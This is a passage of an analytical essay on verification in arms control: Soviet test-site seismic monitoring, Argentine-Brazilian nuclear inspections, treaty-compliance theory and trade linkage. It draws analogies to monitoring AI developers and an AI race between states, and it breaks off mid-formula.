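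Countries have pooled money to compensate victims of nuclear accidents. The United States belongs to a convention, in force since 2015, that would provide up to about $57 million after an American accident, on top of more than $16 billion from the domestic scheme. But a government's contribution to the pool doesn't depend on how dangerous its reactors are.

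## Private scientists who monitored Soviet nuclear tests

Insurers have little influence over governments, but voters and legislators can sometimes make a government change its policy. In the summer of 1986, American scientists with no official role set up seismic stations near the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental campaign group, ran the project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The scientists wanted to show that each superpower could check whether the other had stopped testing. They could not punish anyone for testing, but they could weaken an argument that the US government had long used against a test ban.

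### Why verification blocked a test ban

A 1963 treaty banned all nuclear tests except those underground. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), by the physicists Frank von Hippel, Roald Sagdeev and Thomas Cochran, who all took part in these events, gives two reasons for the exception. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviets could muffle an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern, and Soviet leaders were deeply suspicious of American demands to inspect their territory.

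In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify the agreement for 16 years, and American officials accused the Soviets of breaking it. But rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than rock under the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger from a distance than an equally powerful American one. Cochran (1990) told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

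The fear of muffled tests also had some basis, but less than opponents of a ban suggested. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Амрамина and Пилипенко, 2018), a history of the Soviet-American test-monitoring project, describes a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt mine. The cavern weakened the main seismic signal about 60-fold, when theory had predicted 200-fold, and it muffled the higher frequencies even less.

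The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It believed a complete ban could not be adequately verified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. It also wanted to check that its weapons worked and to develop the "Star Wars" missile defence, the newspaper reported in *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

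If distrust was the real obstacle, the two countries were in something like a stag hunt, and a good monitor could help them stop testing. But if the administration valued its own tests more than an end to Soviet ones, even perfect monitoring would not persuade it to stop.

### How the scientists got in

Cochran, who worked for NRDC, had the idea of monitoring nuclear tests while trying to count secret American ones. He realised that seismometers outside the Nevada site could detect them, but thought nobody would fund a project that watched only the United States. A colleague suggested watching both countries. In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls drafting identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev in January 1986. A Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also ask Reagan to stop testing, which ended that plan.

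Cochran had more success with Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev. Velikhov had proposed a private monitoring laboratory at a conference in October 1985. He and von Hippel organised a workshop in Moscow the following May, where Cochran proposed stations around both test sites. NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement on May 28.

Velikhov had reason to hurry because, according to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev was by then under pressure to resume testing, and Velikhov wanted to protect the moratorium by showing that outsiders could verify it. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who attended the workshop, says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev. Von Hippel and colleagues say that Velikhov sought government approval first.

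The Americans returned in July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that they had no permission to go to Kazakhstan. To get it, Cochran signed a memorandum stating that the project did not need to record nuclear tests. The team reached Kazakhstan on July 9. That day, Communist Party leaders formally approved the stations in the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA nuclear testing grounds* (1986). They also told the propaganda department to arrange a *Pravda* interview with Velikhov and a television report, so they evidently saw the monitors as good publicity.

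A senior State Department official had sent NRDC a letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. Private foundations paid for the American side of the work. Three of them promised half a million dollars each soon after the signing, and NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put its first-year costs at $2.4 million. The scientists therefore didn't depend on either government for their pay, but they needed Soviet permission to keep their instruments running.

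### What the stations could measure

The three Soviet stations formed a triangle around the test site, up to about 300 kilometres away. The scientists later put seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. These instruments recorded higher frequencies than seismologists normally used to study earthquakes. Explosions produce relatively more high-frequency waves, which helps distinguish them from earthquakes.

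In September 1987 the team tested the network with chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons. Waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand happened to arrive about a minute before those from one of the blasts, and the scientists could easily tell the two apart. Charles Archambeau, the project's chief seismologist, said that blasts of this size were comparable to a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled in a cavern. He concluded that monitors could detect such a test from well over 1,000 kilometres away, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987). Close to the site, the network could detect explosions of about 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

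Little of this surprised specialists. A seismic array in Norway had detected a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan in 1979, and seismologists in both countries already knew that the rock under the two sites differed. Амрамина and Пилипенко conclude from interviews with participants that the project mattered mainly as a public demonstration. Politicians had been able to choose whichever expert opinion suited them, which became harder once American scientists were working in Kazakhstan.

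### What each government did next

The Reagan administration made it difficult for Soviet scientists to set up matching stations in Nevada by refusing them full access unless they watched a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method that measures an explosion's power with a cable buried near the bomb. CORRTEX could help enforce the 150-kiloton limit but was of little use for verifying a complete test ban. The Soviet government refused to send its scientists to the demonstration. The scientists visited the United States briefly in November 1986 but had to choose sites for their stations without seeing them, and didn't work in Nevada until 1988.

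Frank Gaffney, who had worked on nuclear policy in Reagan's Defense Department, saw such delays as useful. Cochran quotes him as writing in 1988 that the more time the two sides spent on monitoring methods irrelevant to a full ban, the easier it would be to resist demands for one.

The project had more influence in Congress. On August 8, 1986, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to ban American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviets observed the same limit and accepted stricter verification, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 726*. Paine, who had helped draft the measure, put up a display on the members' route to the vote to tell them about the seismic stations. NRDC reported that several influential moderates saw the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed.

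The stations were not the only reason for the vote. Both chambers had already passed resolutions urging Reagan to reopen talks on a full ban, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Test Ban*. The vote also did not stop any tests. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. The House passed similar limits in 1987 and 1988, but the Senate did not agree, and the United States continued testing.

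In December 1986 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American explosion of 1987. NZPA's *Soviet N-tests to resume* (1986) reported that a White House spokesman called this irrelevant to American policy. The United States tested a weapon in early February. Soviet officials then ordered the Americans in Kazakhstan to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to NZPA's *Soviets to resume N-testing*.

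The memorandum Cochran had signed to get into Kazakhstan gave him little basis for objecting when Soviet officials ordered the stations switched off. The officials argued that the stations were there to verify a ban, not to measure tests. But each order gave outsiders their first official notice of a Soviet test. By September, the Soviets had carried out 16 tests since the moratorium ended.

The monitors showed that verification was possible, but neither government stopped testing as a result. The project may have helped Gorbachev prolong a moratorium he had already begun. *The paradox of state strength* (2009) finds that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing. American policy was harder to influence, which suggests that the administration's objections went well beyond distrust.

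### From the stations to the treaties

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to hold new talks in stages, first to improve verification of the existing limits, then to discuss lower limits, and eventually to end all testing. Before that agreement, the Reagan administration had said that a complete ban wasn't worth discussing while the United States relied on nuclear weapons. Physics Today said the project may have contributed to this shift. Paine credits pressure from Congress, where he was still working for a test ban.

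The talks began with official experiments in 1988, in which each country measured one of the other's nuclear explosions. Paine told Columbia University that the Reagan administration was trying to take control away from the private scientists. He thought one could almost see the experiments as the two weapons establishments colluding to continue testing.

The project's clearest contribution to a treaty was its equipment. Starting in 1988, NRDC and the Academy moved their stations to locations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site, and the Soviets allowed them to record nuclear tests from there. The US government took over the American funding. In 1990 the two countries added new verification rules to the 1974 treaty and named three stations in the Soviet Union that the United States could use. Two of them, Arti and Obninsk, had begun as part of the private project. The United States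 ratified the treaty that year.

It is harder to show that the scientists' work led to the complete ban. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American tests and required talks on a full ban, and negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The law resembled the House measure of 1986, and some of the same people campaigned for both. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so the United States no longer faced the rival it had been racing. The treaty has not entered into force because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Even so, von Hippel and colleagues say that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with it since 1998, although the Trump administration has accused Russia and China of small tests.

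### How a monitor without power can matter

A monitor with no power of its own has to reach people who have some. It can tell voters, customers or legislators that someone is cheating, and they can then withdraw their votes, money or consent. It can also tell them that a rival is holding back. The House measure depended on this second kind of information, because it would have stopped American tests only while the Soviets held back too, and someone had to check that they were. Paine designed it this way to avoid the charge of disarming alone.

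This can fail at several points. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does if the expected penalty for cheating is above 2. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating, the public notices half the time, and legislators then have a 20% chance of imposing a penalty of 20. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 20, or 1.8, which isn't enough. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 2, while doubling the chance that legislators act would raise it to 3.6. Likewise, better seismometers would not have changed the Senate's mind in the late 1980s.

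The monitors also had different audiences in the two countries. Americans could put pressure on Congress, but Soviet citizens had no comparable way to influence their government, so in the Soviet Union the monitors relied on Velikhov's access to Gorbachev.

Velikhov also used their visits to defuse other disputes. In 1987 he arranged for a group that included members of Congress to see a radar station near Krasnoyarsk, which the US government said violated a treaty on missile defence. The visitors agreed that its location broke the treaty, but found it badly suited to directing a missile-defence battle, which was the use the Pentagon feared. Two years later the Soviet government admitted the violation and began to tear the station down, though Washington had been complaining about it long before the visit. Some visitors had annoyed their hosts by calling the station shoddy, and one Soviet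 scientist compared them to guests who go home and tell everyone that your toilets are dirty. Monitors who depend on invitations have to consider whether they will be invited back if they report frankly.

### Journalists who investigate AI developers

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models journalists and other commentators who advise people on whether to use an AI product. These commentators fill a gap in the earlier model by Alalawi and colleagues, in which users punished lax regulators but had no clear way to identify them.

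A commentator can investigate or guess. Investigating costs c and always gives the right answer, while a guess is wrong with probability p. A correct recommendation improves the commentator's reputation by b, and a wrong one damages it by w. If a share y of users follow recommendations, investigating pays when

yp(b + w) > c.

Suppose b is 5, w is 1, and guesses are wrong half the time. If everyone follows recommendations, the left side is 3, so a commentator will investigate at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. If only a tenth of users follow recommendations, the left side falls to 0.3, and investigating isn't worthwhile even at a cost of 0.5.

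This matters for safety because a developer can profit when commentators are careless. In one of the paper's examples, a developer earns 4 if people adopt its product and spends 0.5 to make it safe. If commentators investigate, a safe developer nets 3.5 and an unsafe one gets nothing, because users reject its product. If commentators guess and regulators do nothing, a safe developer nets 1.5 on average and an unsafe one gets 2.

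When commentators investigate developers successfully, regulators have little reason to spend money on enforcement, so they stop. Developers still behave safely, but if the commentators lose interest, nobody is left to check them. Commentators can investigate regulators instead, so that users avoid AI overseen by lax regulators. As in the earlier model, regulators then enforce the rules if the funding at stake exceeds the cost of enforcement, and developers comply if the punishment costs more than safety does.

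Balabanova and colleagues also had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play all four roles. The simulated commentators investigated when accuracy brought a large enough reputational reward. Contrary to the theory, the simulated regulators mostly failed to enforce the rules even when commentators were investigating them.

This approach addresses whether products are safe, not how fast companies develop them. Customers can reject a dangerous chatbot, but they have less influence over a model that a lab uses only internally. A newspaper may be able to pay for tests of a public chatbot, but it can't examine a secret model unless someone gives it access.

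### What outsiders can see of AI

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground even if the state conducting it wants to keep it secret. Training an AI model leaves fewer traces. Outsiders can test the models that companies have released, but these may be well behind the companies' internal models. Satellite images can show new data centres, their cooling equipment and their power supply, which helps analysts estimate how much computing power a company could have. But the images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whether researchers have found how to progress faster with the same chips. METR needed internal data to estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

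Leaks and whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps. An employee may know that a company skipped a safety test or trained a model in secret, which no satellite could reveal. In the model's terms, though, whistleblowers bear the burden of an investigation and may lose their careers, while most of the benefit goes to other people. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) reduces this burden by protecting certain safety employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A rival lab would still have trouble checking one person's account, especially if the company kept the relevant documents secret, and might suspect that the whistleblower had a personal grudge.

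The leak of Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026 did change the company's lobbying, but not the speed of its research. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill. Critics could read the draft and judge it for themselves, and Anthropic needed legislators' votes to pass it. But outsiders couldn't check the redacted evidence for METR's finding about Anthropic's speed, and the company didn't need anyone's vote to continue its research.

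## Argentina, Brazil and the nuclear inspectors

Argentina and Brazil have given inspectors a more secure position than the Soviet government gave its American visitors, whom it could tell to switch off their seismometers at any time. Under a 1991 treaty, each country lets specialists from the other inspect its nuclear plants through a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Neither country has built a nuclear weapon, but their rivalry was already fading when the agency opened, so the agency may deserve only part of the credit.

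### How the rivals let each other in

Argentina and Brazil both wanted to master every stage of making nuclear fuel. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Dunlap describes how this ambition intensified their competition for influence in South America, especially between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, when the military ruled both countries for much of the time. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge recount that each country suspected the other's peaceful programme wasn't entirely peaceful.

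Both countries also rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Its members, except the five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Argentina called the treaty the "disarmament of the disarmed", according to *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order*. The IAEA inspected some plants in both countries under narrower agreements, but each also built uranium enrichment plants that no outsider inspected. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can fuel a reactor or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb.

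| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1980 | The two military governments agree to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy |
| 1983 and 1985 | Civilian rule returns, first in Argentina and then in Brazil |
| 1985 | Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney meet at Puerto Iguazú |
| 1987–88 | The presidents visit each other's enrichment plants |
| November 1990 | The countries set up a common accounting system and begin reciprocal inspections |
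| July 1991 | They sign the treaty that creates ABACC |
| March 1994 | An agreement between both countries, ABACC and the IAEA takes effect |
| 1995 and 1998 | Argentina and then Brazil join the NPT |

ABACC traces its origins to the 1980 agreement. The chronology in Nuclear Engineering International shows that Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other eight months before they signed the treaty creating ABACC.

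### What the inspectors count

Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, they have a motive to catch cheating, because overlooking a rival's secret bomb programme would put their own country in danger. According to *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024), about 50 people from each country serve as inspectors. They aren't permanent employees of ABACC, the inspection agency. The two governments fund the agency and appoint the commission that oversees it.

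The inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. A plant's operator records all the uranium that arrives and leaves, and the inspectors compare the records with what they find:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Suppose a plant begins the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 410 kg left. If the inspectors find 407 kg, 3 kg is missing. But if the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, a shortfall of 3 kg or more will appear by chance about 7% of the time. In a plant with ten times as much uranium and ten times the error, a 3 kg theft would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance.

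Inspectors therefore supplement weighing with seals on containers and cameras that record whether anyone moves material between visits. In 2023 ABACC made about 167 inspections and visits to 76 facilities. Its inspectors took 741 measurements with instruments that leave the material intact, collected 42 samples for laboratory analysis, and wiped surfaces for 55 more samples that could reveal tiny traces of other nuclear work. They applied or replaced 862 seals and had 39 cameras running.

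ABACC inspects a plant more often if someone could quickly turn its material into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that this takes seven to ten days for plutonium metal, but between three months and a year for low-enriched uranium. The detection lag has to be shorter than the time needed to make a weapon, or the other country won't have time to respond. Some inspections are also random and at short notice, according to ABACC's *Our Work*, so a plant can't prepare for them as Gujarat's factories could.

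This kind of bookkeeping also protects commercial secrets. An inspector needs to know how much uranium enters an enrichment plant, how much leaves and how enriched it is, but doesn't need to know how the centrifuges work. Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels. After a long argument with the IAEA in 2004, Brazil let inspectors see more of the surrounding pipes and valves but kept the centrifuges covered.

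The IAEA often inspects alongside ABACC to avoid repeating its work, but it takes some of its own measurements and must reach its own conclusions. This helps protect other countries in case Argentina and Brazil agree to ignore each other's violations, a danger that mutual inspection can't rule out.

### What happens if uranium is missing

ABACC's permanent staff review the inspectors' report and give their conclusions to the national authority responsible for the plant. They follow up any discrepancy immediately, with more urgency if the material is more dangerous. An unexplained discrepancy may count as an anomaly, which the staff report to the commission. The commission tells the country concerned, and informs both governments if one has broken the treaty. That country must then correct the problem.

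ABACC cannot force a country to comply. If one country commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or leave the treaty, and could then restart its own programme. The IAEA can also report a country to the UN Security Council. Like the monitor in the repeated game described at the start, ABACC therefore shortens the detection lag and leaves retaliation to the rival.

### Did the agency end the rivalry?

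By the time ABACC opened, both countries had civilian governments, their presidents had toured each other's enrichment plants, and their diplomats had been cooperating for a decade. Both had also struggled with foreign debt through the 1980s, which made a nuclear race harder to afford. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the armed forces had dug, apparently for nuclear tests. All of this happened before ABACC was founded in 1991, so the agency can't have caused it.

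The inspections may still have kept the rivalry from returning. Civilian presidents had promised restraint, but each country had reason to wonder whether the other's generals would obey or its next government would change course. Presidents with very different politics have since governed both countries, and the inspections have continued. In a stag hunt, regular evidence that the other side is holding back can keep both sides cooperating long after the leaders who began it have left office.

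In 2010 ABACC's Argentine secretary, Antonio Oliveira, suggested the arrangement as a model for North and South Korea or for India and Pakistan (Valente 2010, *Nuclear Safeguards System an Example for the World*). The two Koreas had already promised in 1992 to inspect each other, but the joint commission they set up never agreed on how the inspections would work. This suggests that rivals need some trust before mutual inspection can start.

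### What good compliance can prove

ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections by 2024 without finding a bomb programme. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why a record like this can mislead. It replies to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment mattered little.

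Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compare this to judging the effect of rehearsals on school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may play just as few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and if they sign only those that ask for little more than they already planned to do, they will comply without any threat of punishment.

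The three define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each gains by cheating while the other keeps its tariffs low. To sustain a 5% cut, they need to threaten only two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts require threats of longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

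Arms control gives the argument some support. The SALT II agreement of 1979 between the United States and the Soviet Union left room for each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War was more ambitious, and they broke it repeatedly. Downs and his co-authors admit that the INF and START treaties are awkward for their argument, because INF eliminated a whole class of missiles and START cut warheads by about 40%, both without provisions for enforcement. They answer that Soviet politics was changing so much that nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties.

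On this view, Argentina and Brazil may have been an easy case for inspectors. If both had already decided not to build bombs, they would have passed their inspections whether or not the inspectors could detect cheating.

One reply is that discovery itself can deter cheating, because a country gains less from it if its rival soon finds out. Downs and colleagues respond that discovery matters only because of the reaction it provokes. But if Argentina or Brazil had cheated, the other would likely have resumed its own nuclear programme, and it could have done so without an international court.

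A better reply is that each country's intentions may have depended on what it believed about the other. In a stag hunt, a treaty can prevent a race by keeping suspicion low, even though neither side is tempted to break it. The lack of punishment therefore doesn't make the treaty shallow. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if most problems that treaties address are closer to coordination problems than to prisoner's dilemmas.

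Statistics haven't settled the matter for the NPT either. Suppose 100 countries sign and 95 of them never wanted a bomb. If inspections deter none of the other five, 95% of members comply. If inspections deter three of the five, 98% comply. The compliance rates are almost the same, even though the treaty is valuable only in the second case. The political scientist Beth Simmons writes that almost all studies of how treaties affect states face serious problems of this kind. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which examines whether researchers can isolate the treaty's effect, reports that thirteen quantitative studies of the NPT have reached conflicting results.

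### Where inspectors lacked access or support

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and before 1991 the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared. In practice, inspectors went only where Iraq had said there was nuclear material, and Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium in other buildings. In the inspection game, their chance of detecting this violation was close to zero however often they came. As Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Iraq had come very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the Gulf War. Inspectors got into the hidden sites only because Iraq lost that war.

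The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for undeclared work. Argentina and Brazil had not adopted it by June 2011, when the group of countries that coordinates nuclear export rules began to accept their existing agreement with ABACC and the IAEA as an alternative. Their good record is therefore stronger evidence about the material they declare than about anything they might hide.

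In North Korea, the IAEA did find evidence of a false declaration. The government said in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two sites that might hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA took the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty.

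North Korea suspended its withdrawal that year, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn, and that no country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. But a country that can leave when inspectors get close isn't under much pressure to answer them. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was still raising North Korea at the agency's annual conference, along with Iran and Ukraine (Roca 2026, *Energía nuclear*).

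### How much a state can afford to show

Better access would have helped in both countries. But a government that isn't cheating may still refuse access, because inspections that prove its compliance can also help a rival attack it.

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, with invented numbers, shows when this conflict rules out an agreement. Suppose a state gains 3 by secretly building weapons if inspectors miss them, and loses 2 if inspectors find them. If inspectors catch cheating with probability d, a state that cheats gains 3(1 − d) − 2d on average, so they must catch at least 60% of cheating to deter it.

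The rival gets 5 from keeping the agreement. An attack would bring it 2 without inspections, but 2 + 4d with them, where d is the detection rate, because inspectors also learn where the targets are. The rival will keep the agreement as long as d is no more than 75%. Any detection rate between 60% and 75% therefore suits both sides. But if inspections reveal more about the state's defences, and an attack is worth 2 + 6d, the upper limit falls to 50%. That is below the 60% minimum, so no level of inspection can satisfy both sides, although both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

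In Coe and Vaynman's model, only this conflict makes an agreement impossible. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Their main example is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the service that guarded him. That service had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

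Other scholars doubt that any inspections could have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that American-led investigators did so after the invasion, at modest cost. But those investigators worked in an occupied country, so their success is little evidence of what a sitting government could have accepted.

A state may also want to hide its weakness. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. An AI company that has fallen behind could have a similar reason to keep evaluators out if its investors believe it is ahead.

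### When an outsider can filter what rivals learn

A third party that reports only whether the state is complying can ease this conflict even if it doesn't keep every secret. In the example where no deal was possible, the third party can make one possible by withholding just a fifth of the militarily useful information. At a detection rate of 60%, an attack is then worth 2 + 6 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 4.9, less than the 5 from keeping the agreement.

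But both sides have to trust the inspectors. One side may fear that the inspectors will conceal a violation because they favour its rival, while the other may fear that spies will obtain what the inspectors know, as they did in Iraq. An international staff can increase the risk of spying, since any government that supplies inspectors could include a spy among them.

A machine is sometimes easier to trust than a human inspector. Early in the negotiations over the INF treaty, the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. American officials later proposed a sensor at a Soviet missile factory. It would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. The system could still have missed some violations, but both governments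 decided it was good enough.

Filtering is easiest when inspectors have a narrow question and answering it reveals little else. ABACC's inspectors check whether all the uranium is where it should be. Argentina and Brazil could therefore use each other's citizens as inspectors, with less need for a neutral intermediary.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

The IAEA also helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and this help is part of what NPT members get for giving up nuclear weapons. In a preliminary working paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a similar trade could stop a race to build AI.

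In their model, one of two states is ahead by some number of discoveries. In every round, each state chooses whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner and harms the loser. Until then, a state earns more from knowledge its rival lacks.

Under the proposed bargain, the trailing state does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The trailing state gets technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about losing the race or about the other state's accidents.

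The size of the gap can affect whether both accept. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each round of research costs 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative. The winner then gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4.

| Leader's advantage | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | Prefers to race | Willing to share | Race |
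| Two discoveries | Accepts the deal | Willing to share | Deal |
| Three or more | Accepts the deal | Prefers not to share | Race |

If the follower is too close, it would rather try to win, and if it is too far behind, the leader has little reason to offer it a deal to stop. Lower stakes can also make a deal harder. If losing the race means a loss of only 1 per round, the leader never wants to share, because a race is not threatening enough. In other cases, such as when ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal.

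Paying the follower not to race can fail where sharing knowledge works. As the leader pulls ahead, the follower's threat to start racing again weakens, so the leader will eventually stop paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to remain a threat. The deal can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research, especially if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would do great damage.

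The bargain depends on demanding assumptions. The two states can measure knowledge in agreed units, can't attack or sabotage each other, and care only about their own payoffs. The follower must also let its rival win. For anyone who wants to slow AI down, the largest limitation is that research is all or nothing. The bargain halves the expected harm from research accidents by removing one of the racers, but the leader continues at full speed.

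The model also leaves out the IAEA. Stafford and Trager suggest that an international body could arrange such deals and help punish anyone who broke them. They also imagine an outsider that promises to help whichever racer is safest. If the racers believed the promise, they might behave well enough that the outsider never had to spend anything.

The NPT partly supports their case. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons, then added a commitment to share peaceful technology after other countries objected. But the historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade, because the United States didn't consider itself bound to help members and helped some countries that stayed out. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons. This problem could be worse with AI, since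 a method that improves a medical model may also improve a military one.

### Why uranium is easier to inspect than AI

The plants that make bomb material are few, large and slow, and their work is hard to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is a smaller, quicker job that a state could do at many military bases and pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect inspectors to have more success with the first stage than the second. Training a frontier model in a huge data centre is somewhat like making bomb material, because it takes a lot of equipment and electricity. Research that makes training more efficient is more like building the weapon, because a small team can do it anywhere with enough computing power.

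The inspectors' bookkeeping also works only because stealing 3 kg of uranium leaves the plant with 3 kg less. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. The thief can start using the copy immediately, whereas a state that diverts low-enriched uranium needs months to make a weapon from it, which gives inspectors time to notice.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Agreements are harder to reach when inspectors can't easily tell the two uses apart, and when the technology is so widespread that checking it exposes many other secrets. Advanced AI has both problems. The same chips can train a model for hospitals or for cyberattacks. An inspector who examined a training run closely enough to tell the difference might also learn the methods that put the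 lab ahead.

The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb changes slowly, so inspectors can use the same threshold for decades. But better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of AI capability with less computing power each year, so a limit on computing power that was strict when rivals agreed to it could soon be too loose.

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium, because inspectors can count them, seal them and check where they are. A device that reported only how much computing power a training run used would resemble the sensor at the missile factory and reveal little about a lab's methods. But an AI counterpart to the IAEA would still need a way to find undeclared data centres.

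## Trade rules that tie one issue to another

If Argentina or Brazil broke their nuclear agreement, the other's main threat would be to restart its own programme. The equivalent threat in an AI race is to resume racing, which may not be enough to deter cheating. Countries can strengthen the deterrent by putting something else at risk, such as trade. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) show what this kind of issue linkage can do.

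### Borrowing strength from another agreement

The theory began with companies. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines when meeting in several markets makes it easier for firms to avoid competing hard. A firm that cuts its price in one market may face retaliation in all of them. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) extends this reasoning to countries, with policy areas in place of markets.

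Suppose two countries, each with a discount factor of 0.6, have one agreement on AI and another on trade. Losing 1 in every later round is then equivalent to losing 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ... = 1.5 today.

| | Gain from cheating | Loss in each later round | What that loss is worth today | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Trade alone | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Both, tied together | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |

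On its own, the AI agreement fails because cheating gains 4 and costs 3. The trade agreement holds with 3.5 to spare. Now suppose that cheating on either agreement ends both. A country that means to cheat might as well cheat on both at once, since it will lose both anyway. It would gain 5 and lose 7.5, so it keeps both agreements. In general, if g is the gain from cheating on an issue and l the loss per round, the linked agreements hold when

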